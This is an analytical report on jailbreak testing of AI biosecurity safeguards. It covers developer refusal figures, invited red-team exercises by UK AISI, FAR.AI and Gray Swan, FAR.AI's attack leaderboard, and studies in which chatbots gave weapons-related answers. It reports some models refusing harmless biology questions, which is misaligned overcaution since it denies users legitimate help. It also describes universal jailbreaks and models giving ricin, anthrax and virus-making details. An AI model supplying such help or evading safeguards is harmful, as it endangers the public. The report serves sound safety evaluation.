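OpenAI now reports how often its models refuse harmless biology questions alongside how often they answer dangerous ones safely. The table combines the figures it published for GPT-5.6 with those for GPT-6 Astra. "Severe" and "dual-use" are OpenAI's categories for dangerous biology, and dual-use work has both peaceful and harmful applications. All the figures are for the model alone, without monitors.

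| Model | Severe requests answered safely | Dual-use requests answered safely | Harmless requests not refused | Severe biology jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

The column for harmless requests makes the others much easier to interpret. GPT-5.4 looks safer than GPT-5.2, but it also refused twice as many harmless requests. Readers cannot tell from the refusal rates that Meta and xAI published whether a model scored well by refusing too much. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5 on this test, a result that a less open company might have omitted.

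The last column comes from a separate test, in which OpenAI had other AI models write prompts to get past its models' refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 94.3% of severe requests safely in the ordinary test but resisted only 10.3% of these attacks. OpenAI says the low score is expected, because the attacks were meant to defeat its earlier models.

This difference shows how much the choice of prompts affects any estimate of leakage. If we again assume that the layers fail independently, and that the monitoring system misses 5.2% of dangerous exchanges, GPT-5.6 Sol would leak about 0.3% of the time with the ordinary prompts. An attacker sending 40 of them would have an 11% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. With the adversarial prompts, the model would leak about 4.7% of the time, and the attacker's chance would rise to 85%.

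Astra's 98.2% (95% confidence interval 96.8% to 99.5%) is a large improvement, but it probably makes Astra look more robust than it is, because the prompts that defeated older models were not written in response to Astra's new defences. As a useful precaution, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker it had not used in training. It also ran a second test in which the attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. This test is closer than an average refusal rate to the persistent probing that OpenAI worries about. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

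The smaller models released later that month were less robust. GPT-6 Sol resisted 81.3% of the severe biology attacks and GPT-6 Luna 73.0%, so their safeguards depend more on the monitors. OpenAI treats both models as High in biology, and an attacker can choose whichever model is easiest to break.

The figures for the monitors are harder to compare over time. OpenAI reported 94.8% recall for GPT-5.6 and 83.8% for ChatGPT agent's reasoning monitor, but the newer figure covers the whole monitoring system and comes from a different set of examples. OpenAI reported precision for the older monitor but only recall for the newer system, so some of the apparent gain could come from blocking harmless content more often. As part of its preparation for models at the Critical level, it also reported an early recall figure of 93.5% on red-teamers' prompts for six tasks used as proxies for creating new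 biological threats.

OpenAI has also greatly expanded its automated red-teaming. One part of its work on Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip, counting only the compute used to run the model under attack. This measures OpenAI's search effort rather than the effort an attacker would need. The automated attackers could find jailbreaks more easily than an outsider because they could often see the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which an outsider could not.

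OpenAI's reporting on the model's own refusals is more informative than it was in 2025, though its reporting on the whole system has improved less. The automated red-teaming covered both biology and cybersecurity, with all of Astra's safeguards in place, but OpenAI describes newly found jailbreaks only for cybersecurity. For biology, it says previously known jailbreaks had not become materially more effective, without giving a success rate or the effort needed to find a new jailbreak.

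## Tests by invited outsiders before release

People who test their own company's safeguards may miss the same weaknesses as the colleagues who built them. This is one reason developers also invite outsiders, including hired experts, research organisations and government institutes, to attack a model before its release. Outsiders bring different skills and have less reason to hope that the safeguards hold. But they work largely under conditions the developer sets, and in 2025 the developer usually wrote the public account of what they found.

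### The terms of an invited test

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested safeguards for both OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The developer has a lot of influence over what outsiders test. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI supplied the biological questions that the institutes tried to get answered, and its policy defined misuse. Fixed questions make it easier to compare rounds of testing, but the results show only whether the safeguards block what OpenAI meant to block. If the policy wrongly treats some kind of help as harmless, testers who work from OpenAI's questions may never ask for it.

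Both companies gave the institutes far more access than an attacker would have. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, the internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the monitors that check for dangerous content. OpenAI also switched off some protections, including the system that bans accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says both institutes could work with versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, read internal safeguards reports, and see the classifiers' scores as they tested.

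This access helps testers find weaknesses faster, so the time they need probably understates what an equally skilled attacker would need without it.

The tests vary a lot in length. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent over two weeks.

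### What outsiders found in ChatGPT agent

The 16 experts with biosafety-relevant PhDs who attacked ChatGPT agent were outsiders only in a limited sense, because they belonged to OpenAI's network of red-teamers and had all taken part in its earlier biosafety exercises. They used a pre-release version with early versions of the monitors, and each tried to score as high as possible on a marking scheme based on OpenAI's threat model. Sixteen of their submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds, and another 25 showed the model refusing harmless questions. OpenAI does not report asking them to try again after it dealt with the unsafe submissions.

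FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some but not all layers of the defence. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, which could be a single point of failure. OpenAI reports that FAR.AI still concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested comparably. OpenAI does not say whether it fixed the vulnerabilities.

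UK AISI's results were the most serious. It started with an older model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, it found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's argument treats universal jailbreaks as the main danger. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would give UK AISI the updated system for further testing, but the system card includes no results from that testing.

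CAISI also had early access, but OpenAI does not attribute any biological finding to it. The flaws CAISI later found in ChatGPT agent were in ordinary computer security. They could have let a sophisticated attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that set the agent hard literature questions, also had eight of its staff use a helpful-only version to see what the agent could do for someone with bad intentions. They found that, besides searching the literature better, it could handle several connected parts of a project in one exchange. Their work also showed how easily outside testing can be disrupted. Partway through, the product apparently changed and began answering after one short reasoning step, and its scores on some of the questions fell below o3's.

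SecureBio tested a version of the model that had no refusal training. Its findings therefore help show how much an attacker would gain from a successful jailbreak, but they are not evidence that the safeguards are sufficient.

### Why a patched jailbreak says little about the next one

After OpenAI patched the seven attacks UK AISI had found, that count no longer applied to the product people could use. Readers of the system card would want to know how hard it is to find another.

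Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the seven attacks took the testers about 10 hours to find. The patches would then have made the system little harder to break, and finding another attack would probably take about 10 hours. If instead the first took 2 hours and the seventh 100, the patches would have made the system much harder to break. In both cases, the developer could truthfully report that outsiders had found seven universal attacks and that it had patched them all.

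In the system card, OpenAI answers that another universal jailbreak would be hard to find, but it does not estimate how long finding one would take. The repeated rounds of testing are a better answer, because later attacks tested the early fixes and only the last fixes were released without an outside test. In September 2025, OpenAI added that towards the end of the process, universal attacks on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many flags. This is the most relevant evidence OpenAI offers, because it describes a trend rather than just a count. But OpenAI does not give the hours for any round, so readers cannot tell how much harder the attacks became.

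GPT-5 was released three weeks after ChatGPT agent and used the same monitors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that UK AISI had found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making it less capable. The monitors caught the results of most of these, but one jailbreak evaded every layer of safeguards and was still unpatched at release. Serious attacks evidently remained possible after the seven earlier patches. This evidence is only partial, though, because GPT-5 was a new model and OpenAI does not say when UK AISI found this jailbreak or how long it took.

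OpenAI argued that the flags would have got an attacker banned, but UK AISI worked with the banning system switched off, so the test did not show this. OpenAI's inference is reasonable for one person working from one account. It is weaker for an attacker who spreads the work over several accounts, which OpenAI says it tries to detect, and it does not cover someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person and so skips the development work that triggers flags.

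| Tester and model | Effort reported | What got through | What OpenAI reported about repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 biosafety experts, ChatGPT agent | 179 submissions | 16 submissions above risk thresholds | Fixed each one or judged it allowed; no retest reported |
| FAR.AI, ChatGPT agent | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities | None reported |
| UK AISI, ChatGPT agent | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks | Patched all seven; further testing still to come |
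| FAR.AI, GPT-5 | 80 hours over one week | Several partial vulnerabilities; one possible full bypass that made answers much worse | Working on some of them after release |
| Gray Swan, GPT-5 | 28,367 attempts | 277 jailbreak reports, of six kinds | No repairs reported; said the monitor would have blocked nearly all of a sample |
| UK AISI, GPT-5 | Repeated rounds from May 2025 | Several jailbreaks past the refusals; one past every layer | Still patching the last one at release |

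### How much a clean result is worth

FAR.AI did not find a jailbreak that got high-quality answers past all of GPT-5's safeguards. That is good news, but 80 hours is a short search. Suppose that testers like FAR.AI's find such a jailbreak once every T hours on average, at a steady rate. The chance that they find none in 80 hours is then:

e^(−80/T)

This chance falls below 5% only if T is less than about 27 hours. The result is strong evidence against an average of 10 hours per jailbreak but is quite compatible with an average of 40. For the 40 hours of testing on ChatGPT agent, the corresponding limit is about 13 hours. OpenAI expects an attacker to keep probing for weeks or months, so a system that a skilled person could break in 40 hours might not be safe enough unless OpenAI noticed the attempt.

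Whether a test finds a weakness also depends on who runs it. UK AISI found a way past every layer of GPT-5's defences, while FAR.AI found only a possible one, which badly degraded the answers. UK AISI probably got further partly because it had inside information and was involved for longer. If OpenAI had invited only FAR.AI, the system card would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

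FAR.AI also identified what it considered remaining risks and brittle parts of the GPT-5 safeguards. OpenAI said it was working on some of these, and that its section on remaining risks outlined any it had not addressed. But that section covers broad topics, such as disagreement over which content is dangerous, and describes none of the specific weaknesses FAR.AI found, so readers cannot tell which were still there at launch.

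The GPT-5 test on the platform of Gray Swan, a company that organises large attack competitions, drew many attackers. They made 28,367 attempts, of which about 1% succeeded under the test's marking schemes. OpenAI sorted the 277 successes into six kinds, reviewed ten examples of each, and found that its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two were grading errors. This sample suggests that the monitor stops most such attacks, but with no real misses among 58 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 5%. OpenAI did not report on the other 217 successes. The safeguards also blocked these attackers every four messages on average, which supports OpenAI's claim that persistent attempts are easy to notice.

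Invited tests are therefore most informative when the results are unfavorable to the developer. One working universal jailbreak proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, whatever access the tester had. A search that finds nothing gives a rough lower limit on the effort needed to bypass them, but only for testers of that skill and the version they attacked. Neither result shows that the remaining risk is acceptable.

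### What the government institutes published themselves

In September 2025, both institutes left it to the companies to describe the findings. NIST's short notice, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), contains no results and refers readers to the companies' posts. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the companies gave the institute in-depth access, but also leaves the details to them.

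According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the collaboration. UK AISI neither repeats nor disputes this in its own note, so the public learned the institute's most favourable judgement from the company whose safeguards it had tested.

Anthropic's post openly described the kinds of failure but gave few measurements. The institutes had tested several versions of its classifiers, before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to redesign the structure of its safeguards. Another, which Anthropic was still using to strengthen its defences when it published the post, came from an automated system that the testers had built to improve weaker attacks. Anthropic did not say how many universal jailbreaks the institutes found, how long each took, or how well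 the redesigned system held up when they attacked it again. These jailbreaks were private, so they did not count against Anthropic's forecast, but they show that skilled people kept finding new ones.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably drew out forbidden information that was roughly as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

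That last finding is in tension with Anthropic's argument of May 2025, in which the company found it somewhat reassuring that every jailbreak it had discovered seemed to make the model's answers worse. UK AISI does not name the systems behind its results, but it had tested Anthropic's, and it found that, in general, strong jailbreaks need not make answers much less accurate. The institute also cautions that, in its comparison of biological safeguards, a model that complies with harmful requests is not necessarily dangerous, because the comparison does not measure whether the answers are correct or whether a novice could use them.

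UK AISI also found that the best biological safeguards had become much harder to break. It compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the older system. The newer system required a new jailbreak, which took an expert more than seven hours to develop, about 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

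The 40-fold difference is the clearest published sign that safeguards have improved, but it comes from comparing only two systems. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as an improvement "between model generations", which suggests steady progress. UK AISI does not say that the newer system succeeded the older one or that the same company made both. It also reports that experts needed very different amounts of time to break the biological-misuse safeguards of two recent systems from different developers, and that some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. Some of that difference could therefore come from which developers' systems the institute compared.

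The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort a company puts into them. In its data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Developers also guard against biological misuse more heavily than most other kinds of misuse. Davies (2025), a UK AISI researcher, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

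Seven hours of expert work is a real obstacle, but shorter than many people's working day. UK AISI's figures measure only how long it takes to find a jailbreak, not how long it keeps working or whether the attacker gets banned first.

### The 2026 tests

The clearest public example of a retest that could not be completed came in the spring of 2026, when UK AISI tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. OpenAI had promised further testing after it patched ChatGPT agent. With GPT-5.5, UK AISI tried to check the final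 safeguards but could not because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied, so the public has no independent finding that the repair succeeded.

This case was about cybersecurity, so it is not direct evidence about biological safeguards. UK AISI has published little direct evidence about the biological safeguards on named commercial models since 2025. In its review of that year, it said its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic had uncovered "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new routes to universal jailbreaks, but it did not break the total down by company. Its 2026 reports on named models, as listed on its page *Updates on AISI's work*, deal mostly with cyber abilities and unauthorised behaviour. In October 2026 it assessed one biological safeguard, the removal of dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models (specialised models that anyone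 can download). It judged this effective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. The page lists no similar verdict on the safeguards for Claude or ChatGPT.

OpenAI said that it tested GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release, with external testers taking part. It also said that it had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A larger search makes OpenAI more likely to find a given weakness before an attacker does, but attackers can automate their searches too. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such methods become widely available, the number of hours a human expert needs to find a jailbreak will be a poor guide to how well the safeguards hold.

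## Tests by independent outsiders after release

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can attack it without permission, inside information or an approved list of questions. This puts them closer to a real attacker's position than invited testers, and the developer can't control what they publish. In July 2026, FAR.AI published the most systematic comparison between developers. Three months earlier, an academic study and a newspaper investigation had looked at what chatbots would tell people about biological weapons, mostly in ordinary conversation.

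### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, which had tested OpenAI's safeguards by invitation in 2025, later attacked the leading models of four companies, including xAI (by then SpaceXAI), through their developer APIs. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team collected 67 known jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500, choosing techniques that tend to work. The team fixed every attack in advance and did not adapt it to a model's responses.

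The team then tried to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests asked for dangerous technical details without giving a reason, and half made the harmful purpose clear. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it in any domain where it failed on more than half. They tried the full set only with attacks that also passed a second round of 24 requests. Timm and colleagues called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

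| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

About 6% of random attacks worked on Grok 4.5 and about 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the attacks the red-teamer designed, 77% worked on Grok and 46% on Gemini. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 resisted all 1,500 attacks, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's strong results are not limited to a single release.

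The dollar figures cover only what an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools would pay to use the model. They also leave out the risk of getting caught, because FAR.AI measured whether the safeguards stopped each answer, not whether the model's developer would have noticed hundreds of harmful requests and banned the account. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would spend.

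FAR.AI based its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on these attacks. To meet it, a developer must ensure that no known or easily discovered version of them reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues point out that defining a minimum is much easier than making a full safety case, because the minimum only requires developers to adopt defences that their competitors already use and have publicly described. Failing the standard shows that a model's safeguards are weaker than they could be, but a model that passes may still be too dangerous to release, because the standard does not address how much risk is acceptable.

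### The biological results

Random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models. All 63 of Grok's universal jailbreaks and all 18 of Gemini's were for other domains, so the totals are a misleading measure of how easy it was to get help with biology. Expert guidance produced ten universal biological jailbreaks for the previous model, Grok 4.3, but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break as Grok 4.3, or easier.

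FAR.AI blurred this distinction when it publicised the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), saying that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information in every domain it tested. Such an attack might not be universal in biology, but a reader would easily conclude that anyone with $58 could get reliable help with a biological weapon, which the technical results do not show.

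Biology was probably harder because the companies filter it more heavily. FAR.AI also sent its requests without a jailbreak and recorded how often the company's system rejected them before the model began to answer.

| Model | Biological requests rejected | Chemical requests rejected | Cyber requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81–100% | 0–3% | 81–94% |
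| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97–100% | 0–3% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81–83% | 39% | 0% |

(The ranges show the results for the two kinds of request.)

These figures fill a gap in what Google DeepMind and xAI have published. They show that Gemini has a filter that catches nearly all openly dangerous biology requests. xAI had claimed that Grok 4.20's input filter refuses "almost all" direct requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge. FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5's filter refused about four in five biology requests and two in five chemistry requests, though FAR.AI's requests may cover more than xAI restricts. Grok 4.5 itself refused nearly all the requests that got past the filter. Only one of the 72 biological requests got a harmful answer, even with ten tries at each.

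The absence of universal biological jailbreaks is also less certain than it looks, because FAR.AI used an automated judge that was cautious about calling an answer harmful. Human reviewers who checked a sample found that it had missed 20 of 60 successful biological jailbreaks, a higher miss rate than in any other domain. If an attack worked on all 72 biological requests and the judge missed the same share, it would count only 48 successes, short of the 54 needed for the attack to count as universal. The real miss rate for such an attack may well be lower, because FAR.AI chose the sample to include equal numbers of answers that the judge had passed and failed. The ten attacks on Grok 4.3 also show that an attack could reach that threshold. Still, some attacks that fell just short of it may have been universal.

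Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors do not affect their comparison between models. This is convincing for the totals, where the differences are enormous, but less so for biology, where the judge found no jailbreaks and missing even a few would change the result.

### What finding no jailbreak can prove

FAR.AI tried only a tiny part of the range of possible attacks. Its techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If a share p of those combinations worked, the chance of drawing 1,000 at random and finding none would be:

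(1 − p)^1000

If about 0.3% of the combinations worked, the chance of finding none would be about 5%. Finding none is good evidence that the true share is lower, but with 100 million combinations, as many as 300,000 could still work. The 500 expert-guided attacks make such a large number less likely, because they also failed on Claude and GPT despite working far more often than random ones on the weaker models.

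Where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, it estimates that finding one by random search, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. The estimate is the same for Grok 4.5 in biology as for Claude Fable 5 in every domain, so it reflects how long FAR.AI searched more than how strong each company's defences are. Readers cannot use it to tell which of the four models is safest in biology.

A more serious limit is that the team left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, whereas real attackers learn from their failures. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the team did this because it wanted to set a minimum. Expert teams using adaptive attacks have defeated guarded systems, including every one that UK AISI had tested by the time of Davies's talk. Anthropic responds in its *Statement on the US government directive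 to suspend access to Fable 5* that perfect resistance is probably impossible for now, so it aims to make universal jailbreaks very expensive and to catch them through monitoring.

Anthropic has also changed the safeguard that FAR.AI tested. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which helps explain why the model did so well. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced a narrower filter that still covers fields such as virology and toxicology but lets through many more health and educational questions. In Anthropic's tests, the system with the new filter diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model.

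The change made the model much more useful, and blocking questions about blood tests had been hard to justify. But attackers have more opportunity to disguise a request when the filter has to distinguish harmless biology from dangerous biology instead of blocking nearly everything. Anthropic said it had checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it published no jailbreak results for the filter. This matters more for Fable 5 than for earlier models because Anthropic believes Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that is unavailable elsewhere.

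### Whether the answers were dangerous

None of the three investigations directly tested whether the AI models' answers were accurate and would get someone past a step where they would otherwise have failed. An answer can be alarming because it discusses mass murder fluently and in detail, but it is dangerous only if it meets both conditions.

Timm and colleagues came closest. They counted an answer as a success only if it was specific and relevant and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. They required enough detail for an expert to assess the answer, but didn't have a biology expert assess it. They drew up the lists from another AI model's answers, and the people who checked the judge were experts in red-teaming, not biology.

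They think the answers might still be useful because jailbreaks no longer seem to degrade the most capable models much, and they cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues. According to PulseAugur's summary, *Advanced jailbreaks show minimal capability loss in frontier AI models*, sophisticated jailbreaks degrade models so little that developers may need to re-evaluate their safety cases. This agrees with what UK AISI found in 2025 and makes it more likely that FAR.AI's successful attacks produced useful answers, but it does not prove that any of them did.

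The academic study is much weaker evidence. In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) first put 73 harmless science questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and 21 of them to Meta's Muse Spark. He measured practical detail by counting quantities such as times, temperatures and volumes in each answer. Gemini scored highest of the first three on 78% of the questions, while Claude wrongly refused three questions about storing proteins and growing bacteria. Muse Spark gave more detail than Gemini on many of its 21 questions.

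Richter next tried a set of 21 questions, 11 of which hinted at bad intent. Gemini missed the hint in most of these, and on one question about bacteria it was the only model to give details about a deadly pathogen without being asked. He then held four longer conversations with Gemini, about ricin, anthrax, poison ivy and ammonium nitrate, each 8 to 19 messages long. According to Richter, Gemini gave details of how to produce ricin and anthrax. He held the ricin conversation without logging in to an account.

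If Richter is right about what Gemini wrote, Gemini's safeguards failed by Google DeepMind's own rule, which forbids concrete help with an attack but allows textbook generalities. They would also have failed an easy test, since he mostly just kept asking questions. But no expert checked whether the instructions would work, and Richter verified his descriptions of the conversations only by having Gemini's own browser agent mark them true or false. He concedes that the anthrax information is readily accessible, but argues that a model still adds something by assembling it and helping with problems. That is plausible, though he did not compare Gemini with a search engine.

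His most useful finding is that the conversation took place without a login, which matters regardless of the quality of the answer. Google DeepMind cannot ban the account of someone who never logged in, so it has to rely more on blocking the answer when users are logged out.

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) drew on more than a dozen conversations scientists had shared with the paper. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, supplied several. In his conversations, ChatGPT modelled the spread of pollen over a city after first refusing that kind of help, Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to farming, and Claude described a new toxin for rodents. Another scientist, whom the paper did not name, asked Google's Deep Research tool how to make a virus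 that had once caused a pandemic and received 8,000 words of instructions.

The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, which Richter had not done. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the suggestions for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced attackers often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one. The scientist who received the virus instructions said they contained errors but could still have helped someone significantly.

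All three companies replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google's biology experts judged that Esvelt's conversations with an earlier Gemini model contained only public information, and the company said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the one about the virus. Blocking those questions is hard to reconcile with the idea that the answers were harmless, though a company may reasonably do so as a precaution.

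Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could follow such instructions, comparing a virus to a Swiss watch that a hobbyist tries to take apart and rebuild. Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that relying on the need for hands-on skill creates a false sense of security. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined individual can overcome some practical barriers, but making explosives takes different skills from making viruses.

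The experts' comments suggest that the conversations were more dangerous in the hands of trained biologists than of novices. This complicates both companies' arguments, because Anthropic left brief planning sessions out of its main analysis and OpenAI's latest published threat model has no separate category for experts working with known threats. Kuhn describes someone who fits both gaps, a skilled person who needs a few good ideas rather than months of troubleshooting.

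The Times' evidence also has limits. The scientists chose which conversations to share, so nobody can tell from them how often the models refused. Most of the transcripts remain private, for good reason, so most readers have to trust the experts' summaries.

When Times reporters asked Claude about a microbe that attacks crops, it refused and suggested switching to an older version, which then answered in detail. Anthropic said this was intentional, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. Fable 5 now similarly passes blocked questions to Claude Opus 5. This design is only as safe as the weaker model, and Anthropic treats Opus 5 as capable of significantly helping a novice with known weapons.

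### What a jailbreak does and does not disprove

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed sharply about the importance of a single jailbreak, in a case that concerned cybersecurity rather than biology. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor software flaws that weaker models could also find, and that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases.

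Anthropic then proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks they work for, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily people can find them. The criteria also make sense for biology, but they omit how long a jailbreak keeps working, which matters a lot if an attacker needs help for months.

Claims of "significant obstacles" or "meaningful friction" allow for some successful jailbreaks, so one more does not prove them wrong. A jailbreak would do so if it had all of these properties:

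- It is cheap to find or obtain, so that the search itself does not stop an ordinary attacker.
- It is universal, so that the attacker can get past one problem after another.
- It preserves the model's capability, so that the answers are accurate enough to follow.
- It lasts long enough to cover the project, despite the company's attempts to find and fix it.

An attacker with such a jailbreak would be in nearly the same position as someone using an unprotected model. If the jailbreak lacks any of these properties, the developer can point to a remaining obstacle. But a universal jailbreak that gives accurate help would be enough to refute OpenAI's 2025 claim that users "cannot cause severe harm", even if it were expensive or short-lived.

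None of these tests demonstrated all four properties for biology, though the attacks on Grok 4.3 came closest. One in 50 of the expert-guided attacks was a universal biological jailbreak, so an experienced attacker could find one with little effort. But nobody checked the accuracy of the answers, and FAR.AI did not measure how long the jailbreaks kept working. Grok 4.5 resisted the same attacks about two weeks later, but this would not stop attackers who could still use Grok 4.3. The Times found that companies often leave older versions available after they improve their safeguards.

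How long a jailbreak lasts also depends on whether the people who find it tell the company. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication, and developers that count on fixing jailbreaks quickly are relying on others to do the same.

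| Result | Claim it bears on | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's "significant obstacles" | Supports the claim against fixed attacks from known techniques, but Anthropic has since narrowed the biology filter |
| No universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" | Supports the claim against the same attacks; does not test bans or adaptive attackers |
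| Ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, none for Grok 4.5 | xAI's reliance on refusals and input filters | Strong evidence that the earlier safeguards were weak; the newer ones are better in biology |
| Cheap universal chemical jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | xAI's and Google DeepMind's safeguards, which also cover chemical weapons | Counts heavily against the chemical safeguards, but not directly against the biological ones |
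| Richter's conversations with Gemini | Google DeepMind's rule against concrete help, and its claim that Gemini 3 Pro is below the critical level | Suggests the safeguards missed clear warning signs; does not show that the model is above that level |
| The Times' transcripts | The assumption that attackers need prolonged help | Gives reason to take brief exchanges with skilled users more seriously |

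xAI's standard allows a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. A universal chemical jailbreak got Grok 4.5 to answer at least 15 in 20 of FAR.AI's requests, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one would cost about $102. If xAI's limit covers jailbreaks, Grok 4.5 appears to miss it by a wide margin. If the limit covers only plain questions, Grok 4.5 met it on FAR.AI's chemical and biological requests, but the standard offers little protection against anyone willing to spend that much.

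FAR.AI concludes from the gap between developers that an attacker who fails with one model will try another. Anthropic's safeguards could work as it claims and still do little to reduce overall danger if a comparable model is easy to break. How much this matters depends on whether the easier model is as capable. Google DeepMind says Gemini 3.1 Pro is below even its alert threshold, while Anthropic says Fable 5 can give help that no other model can. If both are right, an attacker who switches from Claude to Gemini avoids Anthropic's safeguards but loses much of the help they wanted.

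## The claim that model weights are safe from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights does not need a jailbreak, because the developer's filters, monitoring and bans do not apply to the stolen copy, and the thief can train away the model's refusals. Anthropic says stolen weights would give an attacker the persistent, unrestricted access at the centre of its threat model.

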